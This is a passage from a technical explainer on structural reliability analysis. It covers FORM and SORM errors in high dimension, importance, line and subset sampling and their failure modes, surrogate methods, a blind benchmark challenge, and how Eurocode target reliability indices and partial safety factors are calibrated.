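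For this reason, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) question in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* whether the design point matters much in strongly nonlinear problems. As Chiron summarises their argument, the design point has the highest density of any failure point, but its neighbourhood holds a negligible share of the probability. Most of the failure probability comes from the part of the failure region inside the ring, so a surface fitted at the design point can be accurate near that point and wrong where most of the probability lies. The argument shows that an accurate result depends on how the surface behaves where FORM never evaluates it. It does not by itself show that FORM fails, since a plane's design point is just as far from the ring and FORM is exact for a plane.

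Structures under random shaking are the usual engineering example. If the structure is linear, its displacement at a given moment is a weighted sum of all the impulses up to then. If the impulses are also normally distributed, the boundary for exceeding a displacement limit at that moment is a plane, and FORM is exact whether there are 1,000 impulses or 10,000. Exceeding the limit at any time during the earthquake is a series system, because it combines many such planes. If the structure yields, earlier impulses change its stiffness and therefore the effect of later ones, so the weights are no longer fixed and the boundary curves.

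Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, concluded that procedures that work well with few variables may become impractical with many, though some forms of Monte Carlo simulation can still handle them. *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* describes a comparison, proposed the same year, that uses three problems covering linear and nonlinear structures with many random variables. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, found that approximate methods are not always suitable for problems with many variables and strong nonlinearity. They recommended advanced simulation for these problems, but said that even simulation may not be applicable in some extreme cases.

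*Surrogate assisted active subspace and active subspace assisted surrogate* (2021) gives figures for the Sobol function, a deliberately difficult test function with one factor for each variable. The reference probabilities below are calculated from the errors the paper reports.

| Variables | FORM | SORM | Reference | FORM runs | SORM runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 182 | 860 |
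| 100 | 0.61 | 0.0051 | 0.018 | 422 | 5,150 |

FORM's estimate of the failure probability is more than 30 times too high with both 40 and 100 variables. SORM's estimate is 7 times too high with 40 variables and 3.5 times too low with 100. (The paper prints a SORM probability of 0.01271 for 40 variables, but its reliability index of 1.14 corresponds to 0.127.)

FORM's index is negative in both cases, which means that the origin, where every input is at its median, lies in the failure region. Yet about 98% of random cases are safe. The origin is highly unrepresentative because the Sobol function, in its standard form, takes its smallest value there. The paper attributes the errors to the function's strong nonlinearity, and they were already present with fewer variables, so the results do not isolate the effect of dimension.

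The run counts are more generally useful. Between 40 and 100 variables, the number of runs grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, n, for FORM and to n² for SORM. For the 100-variable problem, crude Monte Carlo would need 5,500 runs to estimate a probability of 0.018 to within about 10%. SORM used nearly as many runs, and its answer was 3.5 times too low. Crude Monte Carlo would lose this advantage if failure were much rarer.

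### Sampling around the design point

An analyst who distrusts the fitted surface can still use the design point to decide where to sample. Importance sampling draws from a normal distribution centred at that point and reweights each sample, so the estimate is correct on average for a surface of any shape. How well this works in high dimension depends on the weights.

If the sampling distribution is centred at a point c and keeps the original variance of 1 in every direction, a sample's weight is

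w = exp(−|c|²/2 − |c|z),

where z is a standard normal variable. The number of variables does not appear in the formula. With a design point at distance 3, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3 whether there are 10 variables or 10,000. The samples also stay in the ring. With 1,000 variables, moving the centre by 3 changes their typical distance from the origin from 31.6 to 31.8.

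This works well for the 100 curvatures of 0.02. About 16% of the samples fail, and around 1,100 samples are enough for an error of 10%, compared with 2.7 million for crude Monte Carlo. The analyst would also find that FORM's estimate was 36 times too high.

Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, identified two ways to lose this advantage. One is to change the variances, for example by narrowing the distribution to concentrate samples near the design point. They found that the covariance matrix must stay close to the original. Suppose an analyst reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.9 in every direction. With two variables, this raises the average squared weight by about 6%. With 1,000 variables, the small increases from each variable multiply together and raise the average squared weight by a factor of about two trillion. The number of samples needed rises with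 it.

The other mistake is to centre the distribution on failures found by random sampling. With 1,000 variables, a random failure lies about 32 from the origin, and samples drawn around it lie about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the origin, well outside the ring. The weight formula with |c| = 32 gives typical weights of around e^(−500), which vary enormously between samples. Au and Beck concluded that distributions built from random pre-samples are generally not applicable in high dimension. The design point works better as a centre because it is much closer to the origin.

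Even with the right centre and variances, the method can fail if the surface is strongly nonlinear. An extreme example is a structure with 1,000 variables that fails outside a sphere of radius 34, as it might if failure depended on the total energy of 1,000 impulses. The failure probability is about 0.0004. Every point on the sphere is a design point, and FORM at any one of them gives about 10⁻²⁵³. If importance sampling is centred on one of these points, almost all its samples lie about 46 from the origin. Every sample is a failure, which can misleadingly suggest that the method is working. The weights are so small that after a million samples the estimate would almost certainly be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 240,000 samples to estimate this probability to within 10%.

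Chiron reports that design-point sampling has worked with up to 1,000 variables when the limit-state function was not strongly nonlinear. Katafygiotis and Zuev call it "practically impossible" to choose a suitable fixed sampling distribution for general nonlinear problems with many variables. Their claim is limited to general problems and fixed distributions. In the sphere example, an analyst who knew the shape could sample at larger distances in every direction, and adaptive methods try to learn such a distribution as they go. Zhang (2025) says importance sampling, subset simulation and related methods perform robustly, but still considers their accuracy and computational demands a challenge when each model run takes a lot of computation and the problem has many inputs, strong nonlinearity or a very low failure probability.

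### Many variables but few directions that matter

The paraboloids and spheres above are artificial, and engineers can fairly object that the approximation usually works better on real structures. Alibrandi and colleagues accept that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but they criticize it for giving no indication of how accurate the result is.

FORM often works partly because many variables act only through a few combinations. If G depends on k directions and is constant along all the others, the surface has no curvature in those others, so they add no error. The problem is then as hard as one with k variables, however many the model has. Barbato and colleagues developed a way to plot a surface in many variables near its design point, using a few principal planes. FORM can still be inaccurate when only a few directions matter, since one strongly curved direction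 is enough to make a plane fit poorly, but fitting a curved surface in two or three directions is manageable.

Random fields, which describe a property that varies from place to place, often simplify in a similar way. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) studies a differential equation with a lognormal coefficient that varies randomly along a line. In principle the coefficient at every point is a separate random variable, but neighbouring values are so strongly related that ten standard normal variables capture about 93% of the field's variability. With those ten, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.000466, which is 38% above the reference value of 0.000338, a small error compared with others in this section. FORM's estimate was above the reference at every mesh size, as expected if the failure region is convex, although the paper could not prove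 that it is.

Newer methods first identify the important directions, then fit a fast approximation of G, called a surrogate, using only those directions. Ehre (2021) also estimates the error from both steps and uses that estimate to choose where to run the full model next. The test problems have between 2 and 869 variables. The method doesn't need the slopes of G, so it works with a program that returns only the value of G.

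A problem can also appear to have a low effective dimension when it doesn't. The active subspace method, a common way to find the important directions, averages the squared slopes of G over random inputs and keeps the directions with the largest averages. For the surface with 100 curvatures of 0.02, write G = 3 + 0.01(y₁² + … + y₁₀₀²) − y₁₀₁. The slope along y₁₀₁ is always −1, and the slope along each other axis is 0.02yᵢ, whose square averages 0.0004. The y₁₀₁ direction therefore accounts for 1/1.04, or 96%, of the total, and an analyst could reasonably conclude that the problem has only one important direction.

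The error depends on how the analyst treats the other 100 variables. A plane drawn at the design point fixes them at zero, their medians, which gives G = 3 − y₁₀₁ and a failure probability of Φ(−3), 36 times too high. A surrogate fitted to randomly drawn points does something close to averaging over them. Averaging gives G = 4 − y₁₀₁ and a failure probability of Φ(−4), which is only 15% too low.

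## What can be proved about the error, and what simulation can check

FORM can overestimate or underestimate the failure probability, and its output does not show which. A few bounds on the error hold in any number of dimensions, but each requires the failure surface to meet a certain condition. An analyst who can't show that the surface meets any of these conditions can test the estimate by simulation, but each kind of simulation can also miss part of the failure region.

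### Bounds from the distance

If the design point really is the nearest failure point, every failure lies at least β from the origin. The failure probability therefore cannot exceed the probability of landing that far out:

p ≤ P(u₁² + … + uₙ² ≥ β²).

The sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. With two variables, the bound is exp(−β²/2), the probability of falling outside a circle of radius β. The bound grows quickly as the number of variables increases.

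| Variables | Bound for β = 3 | Bound for β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0000037 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.0053 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

If we know only the distance β to the nearest failure, the best upper bound on the failure probability is the probability of falling outside the sphere of radius β, because a structure that fails everywhere outside that sphere reaches the bound exactly. The distance gives no useful lower bound, since the failure region around the design point might be tiny. With ten variables and β = 3, the failure probability could be anything from almost zero to 53%.

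### Bounds from convexity

A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the failure region is convex, the failure probability is at most Φ(−β), the probability of falling beyond the tangent plane at the design point. Suppose some failure point v lay on the origin's side of that plane. Every point on the segment from the design point to v would then be a failure. But the segment initially gets closer to the origin, so some of those failures would be nearer the origin than the design point, which is impossible because the design point is the nearest failure point. The whole failure region therefore lies beyond the plane.

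If the safe region is convex, Φ(−β) is a lower bound on the failure probability. The open ball of radius β around the origin is safe, and the design point lies on its boundary. Because the design point is outside the convex safe region, some plane through it has the whole safe region on one side. That plane can't cut through the ball, so it must be the tangent plane at the design point. Everything beyond it fails, and that half-space has probability Φ(−β).

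If the failure region is convex, the search also cannot stop at the wrong point. Any point on the region's surface that passes the stopping tests is the nearest one to the origin, because the tangent plane there separates the origin from the whole failure region. If the safe region is convex instead, several points can pass the tests, but each still gives a lower bound on the failure probability.

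These bounds can be loose. The failure region beyond the surface with 100 curvatures of 0.02 is convex, so FORM's estimate of 0.00135 is an upper bound, but it is 36 times the true probability.

Sometimes an analyst can tell from the formula for G whether the failure region or the safe region is convex. The failure region is convex if G is a convex function of u, and the safe region is convex if G is concave. For the beam with the lognormal load, G = 60 + 6u₁ − 28.99 exp(0.262u₂) is concave, so the safe region is convex and FORM's estimate of 0.0050 must be too low. Numerical integration confirms this, giving 0.0053.

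The physics of a problem can also show that the safe region is convex. Suppose a building stays elastic under 1,000 normally distributed impulses and fails if its roof moves too far to either side at any of 1,000 moments. Each moment gives two parallel planes, and the safe region lies between the planes of every pair, so it is convex and Φ(−β) is a lower bound on the failure probability. Adding up the probabilities beyond all 2,000 planes gives an upper bound. If every plane is at distance 5 from the origin, the failure probability is certain to lie between 0.00000029 and 0.00057, but the upper bound is 2,000 times the lower.

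### Establishing the conditions from model runs

When g exists only as a program, a finite number of runs can disprove that the failure region is convex but can't prove it. Two failed cases with a safe case halfway between them are enough to disprove it.

If the analyst knows the steepest slope L that g can have, they can run the model to prove that a design point is the nearest, because each run with a positive g rules out failure within a distance g/L of the point tested. Together, the runs must clear the whole ball of radius β around the origin. If β is 3 and each run clears a radius of 0.5, this takes at least 6ⁿ runs for n variables, because the small balls must have at least as much total volume as the large one. That is 36 runs for two variables and about 60 million for ten.

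If g has a formula, interval arithmetic can compute guaranteed limits on g over a whole box of inputs. The analyst discards boxes where g is certainly positive and splits the rest. The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of variables, and the technique doesn't apply to a program that only returns single values.

Gerasimov and Vořechovský come close to bounding what remains unknown in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*. Their algorithm joins the points already evaluated into a mesh of simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). It labels a simplex safe if all its corners are safe, failed if all have failed, and mixed otherwise. The space outside the mesh counts as unexplored. Because the input distribution is known, the algorithm can compute the probability of each of these four regions. It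 then chooses the next point where the result is expected to classify the most probability.

Gerasimov and Vořechovský warn that the labels can be wrong, because a small closed failure region can go unnoticed inside simplices whose corners are all safe. If the safe region is known to be convex, this cannot happen, and the probability outside the safe simplices is an upper bound on the failure probability. Gerasimov and Vořechovský say the algorithm is most effective with no more than eight variables.

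### Importance sampling and line sampling

To check FORM by importance sampling, an analyst might draw 1,000 cases around the design point and run the model on each. Each failure counts as its importance weight, and each safe case counts as zero. The average of these values is the estimate of the failure probability, and their standard deviation divided by √1,000 is its standard error.

If the result differs from Φ(−β) by many standard errors, FORM is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that FORM is right, because both calculations start from the same design point and can miss a failure region elsewhere. The standard error measures only the variation among the cases drawn. It can also be misleadingly small when there are many variables and the surface is strongly curved, as with the sphere in 1,000 dimensions.

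As a safeguard, the analyst can also run some cases from the original distribution. If 1,000 of these cases contain no failures outside the known region, the probability of such failures is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any failure surface in any number of dimensions, but 0.3% is far above the probabilities engineers usually care about.

Line sampling, which Koutsourelakis and colleagues introduced in 2004, uses the design point only for its direction α. The analyst draws a random position in the directions perpendicular to α, then moves from there parallel to α until g reaches zero, at some distance c. The chance of failure along that line is Φ(−c). Averaging over many lines gives

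p ≈ (1/N) Σ Φ(−cᵢ).

If the surface is a plane, every line gives c = β and a single line is enough. For the surface with 100 curvatures of 0.02, c averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Fewer than 50 lines would give the failure probability to within about 10%, and finding the crossing on each line takes a few model runs. Line sampling also works for the fourth-power surface in 101 variables, which has no curvature at its design point, because the lines measure the boundary where typical cases lie.

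The standard error comes from the spread of the values Φ(−cᵢ), so it can be zero even when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the lines run in the direction of part 1 in the machine with 100 independent parts, each of which fails beyond 4 standard deviations. Each line gives exactly Φ(−4) unless another part has already failed at the line's random position. With 100 lines, there is a 73% chance that they all give this value, in which case the standard error is zero and the estimate is 100 times too low.

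Searching each line in both directions helps in some cases. In Breitung's two-branch example, lines drawn towards the point at distance 6 miss the straight branch at distance 5, which lies in the opposite direction. Searching backwards along any of these lines would almost certainly find it.

### Subset simulation

Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001) needs no design point. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

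P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F|Fₘ).

Each Fᵢ is the set of cases where g falls below a threshold aᵢ, and the thresholds decrease towards zero. With typical settings, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Draw 500 random cases and run the model on each.
2. Set a₁ so that the 50 cases with the lowest g fall below it. This makes the estimate of P(F₁) equal to 0.1.
3. From each of these 50 cases, start a Markov chain, a sequence of small random moves. Reject any move that takes g above a₁, and accept the others in proportions that preserve the original distribution. Chains of ten cases each give 500 cases inside F₁.
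4. Choose a₂ from these cases in the same way, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Estimating a failure probability of 0.00000029 takes six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and a last step of 0.29, for a total of about 3,200 model runs. Crude Monte Carlo would need 350 million runs for a 10% error.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is √((1−P)(1+γ)/(NP)) for a level with N cases and conditional probability P. The term γ accounts for the similarity of successive cases in a chain. The coefficient for the whole product is the square root of the sum of the squares of the levels' coefficients. In this example it is at least 34%, and higher once γ is included.

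Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, examined the assumptions behind this calculation, which treats the product as roughly linear in its factors and each factor's estimate as unbiased. A confidence interval based on the result also requires the estimates to be roughly normally distributed. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard two-variable example, and the estimates were strongly skewed. Their logarithms were close to normal, so an interval for the logarithm would make more sense.

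Rashki, Faes and colleagues also note in *Asymptotic subset simulation* that the usual formula, which treats the levels as independent, tends to understate the variation. But these corrections concern only the spread between runs. If almost every run misses the same failure region, their estimates will agree and the spread will not reveal the error.

### Breitung's objection

The chains start from the cases with the lowest g at the previous level, so each level mainly samples near those cases. Breitung describes the method as finding the lowest part of g near the origin and then following it outwards, on the assumption that the lowest point does not jump elsewhere.

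His two-branch example shows how reliable a wrong estimate can look. The threshold a₁ is about 0.5, and the chance that a random case lies below it on the straight branch is about 1 in 300,000. With 500 initial cases, only about one run in 600 starts with a case on that branch. Almost all the other runs follow the parabola and give about 3.7 in ten billion. The coefficient of variation would be 41% if all the cases were independent, and perhaps double that in practice, but the estimate is nearly 800 times too low. If the analyst repeats the calculation 100 times as a check, there is an 85% chance that all 100 runs miss the straight branch.

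A typical run gives an estimate that is far too low. One run in 600 starts on the straight branch and gives an estimate hundreds of times too high, because a single case out of 500 greatly overstates how common such cases are. Averaged over a very large number of runs, the estimate would be roughly correct, so calling it systematically biased, as Breitung does, is not quite exact.

In another of his examples, the limit-state function is g = 0.1(52 − 1.5x₁² − x₂²), where x₁ is standard normal and x₂ is standard normal up to 3.5 but has a much heavier Pareto tail above that. Near the origin, x₁ lowers g faster, so the samples move along the x₁ axis and the early levels give almost no information about the tail of x₂. Most failures, however, come from large positive values of x₂. By direct calculation, the failure probability is about 2 in a million, while the two ends of the x₁ axis account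 for only about 7 in a billion.

Breitung also argues that the result depends on how the analyst writes g. In his example, a system fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4, which has a probability of about 0.0000320. With g as the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation finds the branch at distance 4. Breitung then replaces 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped function that is also zero at u₂ = −4, and reports an estimate of 0.00000029, about 110 times too low. His printed formula doesn't produce this estimate, because the S-shaped function never exceeds 0.5 and is therefore the smaller term almost everywhere. Dividing 5 − u₁ by 10 makes the example behave as he describes, with about 99% of the first level's cases on the wrong branch.

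Breitung's evidence about symmetric failure regions is weaker. He ran subset simulation 50 times on g = 15 − |u₁u₂|, which has four design points at equal distances from the origin. Nine runs ended with samples near all four points, 29 near three, 11 near two and one near a single point. Runs that lose design points needn't underestimate the probability here, although Breitung suggests they will. By symmetry, the conditional probability at each level is the same in all four regions, so samples from three of them still estimate it correctly, which they might not if the regions differed.

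### Replies and later variants

Breitung's examples show that subset simulation relies on g decreasing in a way that leads the samples to the failure region. Zuev and colleagues, whom Breitung quotes, therefore go too far when they describe the method as suitable for general reliability problems because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

Au and Wang's book on the method includes a case in which the samples move toward the failure region but have trouble reaching it. They suggest plotting the estimated probability against the threshold and looking for a sudden bend. In the two-branch example the plot would show no bend, because the samples never leave the parabola.

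Taking more samples eventually works, as Breitung accepts. In the two-branch example, a first level of about 300,000 cases would include, on average, one on the straight branch. Crude Monte Carlo would need far more cases than that, but an analyst who sees a stable estimate from 500 cases per level has no reason to increase the number 600-fold.

Rashki and colleagues keep the levels but define them by increasing the spread of the inputs rather than relaxing the threshold on g. The first level doubles every standard deviation and counts actual failures, so it doesn't matter how g behaves in the safe region. Later levels shrink the spread back to its true value. Rashki and colleagues tested this on one of Breitung's counterexamples, a "metaball" function that is safe near either of two centres and fails far from both.

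| Method | Estimated failure probability | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0.000015 | 10,000,000 |
| Subset simulation | 0.00000026 | 5,500 |
| Sequential importance sampling | 0.00000017 | 10,000 |
| Subset simulation with scaled inputs | 0.0000155 | 7,321 |
| Extrapolation from a few scaled levels | 0.0000121 | 2,367 |

Ordinary subset simulation gave an estimate 58 times too low, while the scaled version agreed with crude Monte Carlo to within its sampling error of about 8%. Rashki and colleagues acknowledge that scaling can fail when a failure region is an island with safe cases beyond it, because the levels are then no longer nested.

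FORM can also fail on the same test function. With one value of a constant in the function, a search from the origin found the important failure region, and ten searches from random starting points found four design points. When the constant was changed slightly, all eleven searches missed the important region. In *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), Breitung advises finding the design points first and then refining the estimate by importance sampling. With the changed constant, this would not have helped unless the search had used more or better starting points.

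Subset simulation can also succeed where a simple FORM search fails. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) includes a test with two curved and two straight failure branches and a failure probability of 0.0000000056. A FORM search from the origin stops on a curved branch at distance 7 and misses the straight branches, which are closer, at distance 5.83. Its estimate is about 4,400 times too low. With ordinary subset simulation, more than a third of the cases in the first level lie on the straight branches, so the chains can follow those branches.

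Some researchers now treat subset simulation as the standard for judging other methods. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) compares language-model agents' answers with reference answers on 20 problems. Eighteen of the reference answers come from crude Monte Carlo, but those for the two rarest events come from subset simulation. If an agent also chose subset simulation for those two, both answers could miss the same branch and still agree.

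### Surrogate models near the surface

The analyst can run the simulation on a surrogate instead of the full model, because the surrogate is fast enough to evaluate millions of times. The failure probability depends only on the sign of g, so most methods try to make the surrogate accurate near the limit-state surface and accept larger errors elsewhere. In *Active learning for structural reliability*, Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret describe a common loop. The analyst runs the model at a few tens of points, fits a surrogate, estimates the failure probability from it and checks whether the estimate has settled. If it hasn't, the analyst adds a model run where it should help most and refits the surrogate.

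Kriging, or Gaussian process regression, is a popular surrogate because it gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every point. The AK-MCS method computes U = |μ|/σ for a large set of random cases. Under the surrogate, the chance that μ has the wrong sign is Φ(−U), so the method runs the true model where U is smallest. It commonly stops when U is at least 2 for every case, so that the estimated chance of misclassifying any one of them is at most 2.3%.

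The final estimate comes from counting failures among these cases. Its standard error measures only the sampling error in that count, so with millions of surrogate evaluations it can be tiny even if the surrogate is wrong. The values of U account for surrogate error only if the statistical model of g is right, and that model usually assumes g varies about equally fast everywhere. In the two-branch example, g changes by about 0.1 per unit along the diagonal near the origin and by 1 per unit on the far branch, so a surrogate fitted to the flat part would give error estimates that are too small for the steep part.

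Moustapha and colleagues point out that when the failure probability is very small, the random cases may not include a single failure, in which case the loop never examines the failure region. A variant called AK-IS draws the cases around a FORM design point instead, which brings back the risk of missing other design points. Another variant uses Markov chains to spread its cases and reduce that risk. Moustapha and colleagues tested 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method and selection rule on 20 problems, and concluded that surrogates work best with advanced sampling methods. They left out problems with hundreds of variables.

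*Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes a method that fits local surrogates within subset simulation. On a version of the four-branch test with a failure probability of 0.00226, the method needed about 349 runs of the true function on average, compared with 2,035 for an earlier method that also combined surrogates with subset simulation. This test is less demanding than Breitung's examples because all four of its branches are fairly close to the origin.

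*Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann et al.) describes a surrogate method, credited to Li and Xiu (2010), that comes with a simple guarantee. The analyst chooses a margin η and relies on the surrogate's sign only where its value is above η or below −η. In the buffer zone between, the analyst runs the true model instead. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than η, its sign is always correct outside the buffer, so every case is classified correctly and only sampling error remains.

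An analyst rarely knows the largest error, but the average squared error also gives a bound. A case can be misclassified only if the surrogate's error there exceeds η. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error that large is at most (ε/η)², where ε is the root-mean-square error under the input distribution. To keep this bound below one in ten million, η must be more than 3,000 times ε, so for rare failures the surrogate must be extremely accurate or the buffer very wide.

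Li and colleagues' later method removes the need to choose η. It sorts the cases by how close the surrogate's value is to zero and runs the true model on them in batches, starting with the closest, until the estimate stops changing. This uses fewer runs but gives up the guarantee, because the estimate can stop changing while misclassified cases remain further down the list. Gaymann and colleagues instead fit additional local surrogates in the buffer zone, and warn that too few or badly placed initial runs can bias the result.

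### Shared and blind tests

Most methods come with examples chosen by their inventors, so shared tests are better evidence. Schuëller and Pradlwarter's *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2007) compared the accuracy of recently proposed methods, and the computation they required, on common problems.

From March to December 2019, TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran a stricter test. The *Introduction* to its Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 criticises earlier comparisons for letting analysts explore a problem unrealistically and for disclosing only the final results. TNO kept the limit-state functions hidden on a server, and participants submitted input values and received values of g.

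*Challenge problems*, from the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, lists 16 problems with a single limit-state function and 11 systems with several. Participants could make at most 10,000 evaluations per problem. With that many, crude Monte Carlo can reach a 10% error only if the failure probability is about 1% or more. Some functions returned no value for certain inputs, as a finite-element program does when it fails to converge.

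The organisers anonymised the entries, so the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Results* doesn't identify which ones used FORM, and it shows the submitted reliability indices only as plots against the reference values. The organisers later published the functions, and some are simple enough that FORM's answer can be worked out by hand. The table gives these answers for five problems, with reference values from the Structural reliability benchmarking framework's *Reliability problems*. RP22 was only in the tutorial set.

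| Problem | Variables | FORM at one nearest point | Reference | FORM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP22, a parabola | 2 | 0.0062 | 0.00416 | 1.5 times too high |
| RP24, a fourth-power curve | 2 | 0.0062 | 0.00286 | 2.2 times too high |
| RP28, a product of two normal variables | 2 | 0.000000048 | 0.000000146 | 3 times too low |
| RP33, two planes | 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00257 | 1.9 times too low |
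| RP54, a sum of 20 exponential variables | 20 | 0.056 | 0.000998 | 56 times too high |

These five are not a representative sample, and a careful analyst could do better on some of them. RP33 has two design points at distance 3, and combining their planes gives the exact answer. RP28 also has two nearest points, at distance 5.33, and adding their probabilities reduces the error to 34%. But a search from the origin passes between them and stops at a third point, at distance 5.43, where FORM's answer is five times too low.

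In RP54, failure means that the sum falls below 8.951. The error is large because the failure boundary curves equally in 19 directions at the design point. Correcting for curvature lowers the estimate to 0.0036 with Breitung's formula, 0.0019 with the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula, and 0.0013 with Adhikari's formula for many small curvatures, which is still about 30% too high. In RP24, curvature corrections don't change the estimate, because the boundary is a fourth-power curve with zero curvature at the design point.

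The convexity bounds predict the direction of all five errors. RP22, RP24 and RP54 have convex failure regions, so FORM had to be too high. RP33 has a convex safe region, and so does RP28 apart from a corner with negligible probability, so FORM had to be too low. RP28 has only two variables, so the chi-square bound is also useful there, and together with the two tangent planes it places the failure probability between 0.000000096 and 0.00000067. Participants could not have used these bounds with certainty during the challenge, because they could not see the formulas.

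## What engineers take the computed number to mean

How much these errors matter depends on how engineers use the computed failure probability. They mostly compare it with a target or use it to set the safety factors in a building code, and it can serve both purposes even when it is wrong. They rarely use it to predict how many buildings will collapse.

### Target indices

In *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, Vrouwenvelder describes how most codes handle risk. Code writers roughly assess the consequences of each kind of failure, choose an acceptable minimum reliability, and translate that minimum into safety factors. Designers apply these factors without needing to compute a probability.

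BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, recommends these minimum values of β.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | β for 1 year | β for 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm storage buildings, greenhouses | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

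The two columns of β express roughly the same requirement. A building has more chances to fail in 50 years than in one, so its 50-year index is lower. If each year is independent, a one-year index of 4.7 corresponds to a 50-year index of 3.8.

The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps 3.8 as its central reference value. Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the revision, explains in the presentation *EN 1990 Eurocode* that national authorities set the target. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015) lets designers weigh risks directly, work to a target failure probability, or apply safety factors.

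The targets also depend on what safety costs. JCSS derives its one-year targets from cost-benefit analysis, so for failures with minor consequences the target is 3.1 where extra safety is expensive and 4.2 where it is cheap, a 73-fold difference in failure probability. For an ordinary office building, the JCSS target is 4.2 and the Eurocode's is 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability about ten times lower.

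### From an index to safety factors

Engineers can use the design point to turn a target β into safety factors. In the earlier hand calculation, the beam's resistance and load were normally distributed, β was 3, and both variables equaled 49.2 at the design point. Codes start from cautious "characteristic" values, such as the strength that 95% of beams exceed (here 50.1) and the load exceeded only 5% of the time (here 43.2). Dividing 50.1 by 49.2 gives a factor of 1.02 for resistance, and dividing 49.2 by 43.2 gives 1.14 for load. These are called partial factors because each covers part of the uncertainty. A designer who divides the characteristic strength by 1.02, multiplies the characteristic load by 1.14, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load will reach β = 3 for this beam.

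A code can't give every beam its own factors. The Eurocodes recommend factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.5 for all variable loads, including wind, snow and people. The resulting reliability therefore differs from one structure to another.

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) measured how much β differs among designs that satisfy the code. For each of 810 cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode with various mixtures of load, they worked out the smallest design the code allows and computed its β. The code offers three rules for combining loads, and each country chooses one. The average 50-year β, weighted by how common each case is, was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on the rule. Under the rule with the highest average, individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5.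 If the corresponding failure probabilities were real frequencies, some structures that satisfy the code would be 2,400 times as likely to fail as others.

Köhler and colleagues then looked for factors that would bring β closer to 3.8 in every case. Minimising the weighted sum of squared differences from that target gave factors of 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed loads such as people and furniture. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

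The committee did not adopt factors like these. Formichi quotes the reasons from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues: the theoretical basis was open to question, the track record of existing buildings showed no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. So the committee gave more weight to decades of acceptable buildings than to the computed optimum. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that the discussion is still going on.

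### Why a shared error cancels

Suppose a method computes every failure probability as a tenth of its true value. Accepted older designs with a computed probability of 7 in 100,000 then have a true probability of 7 in 10,000. A committee that wants new designs to be as safe as the old ones sets the factors so that the new designs' computed probability is also 7 in 100,000. Their true probability is then also 7 in 10,000, so they are as safe as the old designs despite the error.

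An insurer who read the same number as a frequency would set money aside for seven failures among 100,000 buildings, but 70 would fail.

The error cancels only if it is about the same for the old and new designs. That is plausible for two similar concrete beams, but much less plausible for two kinds of structure with differently shaped failure surfaces. In the section on high dimension, the two surfaces with 100 slight curvatures had the same β, so a committee matching them by β would have treated them as equally safe, even though the failure probability for one was about 640 times that for the other.

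Köhler and colleagues similarly say that the absolute values of β in their results depend on the assumptions, while the spread between design cases is more robust. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, which analyses the same code, supports their caution. It found average indices generally above the target of 3.8, whereas all three of Köhler and colleagues' averages fall below it. Both papers found a large scatter.

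Sometimes engineers have no older designs to compare with. Gosling (2024), in *Exploring the potential of adaptive Monte Carlo simulation with importance sampling*, discusses plans for a Eurocode on tensioned membrane structures, such as fabric roofs, which have never had a design code. Calibrating the code's factors requires a computed failure probability, and these structures are strongly nonlinear. Gosling tests the calculation on a suspended cable with an uncertain load and sag. FORM gives β = 3.83, just above the target, and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000. Importance sampling with only 20 samples gives 3.6 in 100,000. The results agree fairly well for so few samples, but both calculations use the same design point and assumed distributions. If those distributions are wrong, the error won't cancel out, because there is no long-accepted membrane code whose computed reliability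 would contain the same error.

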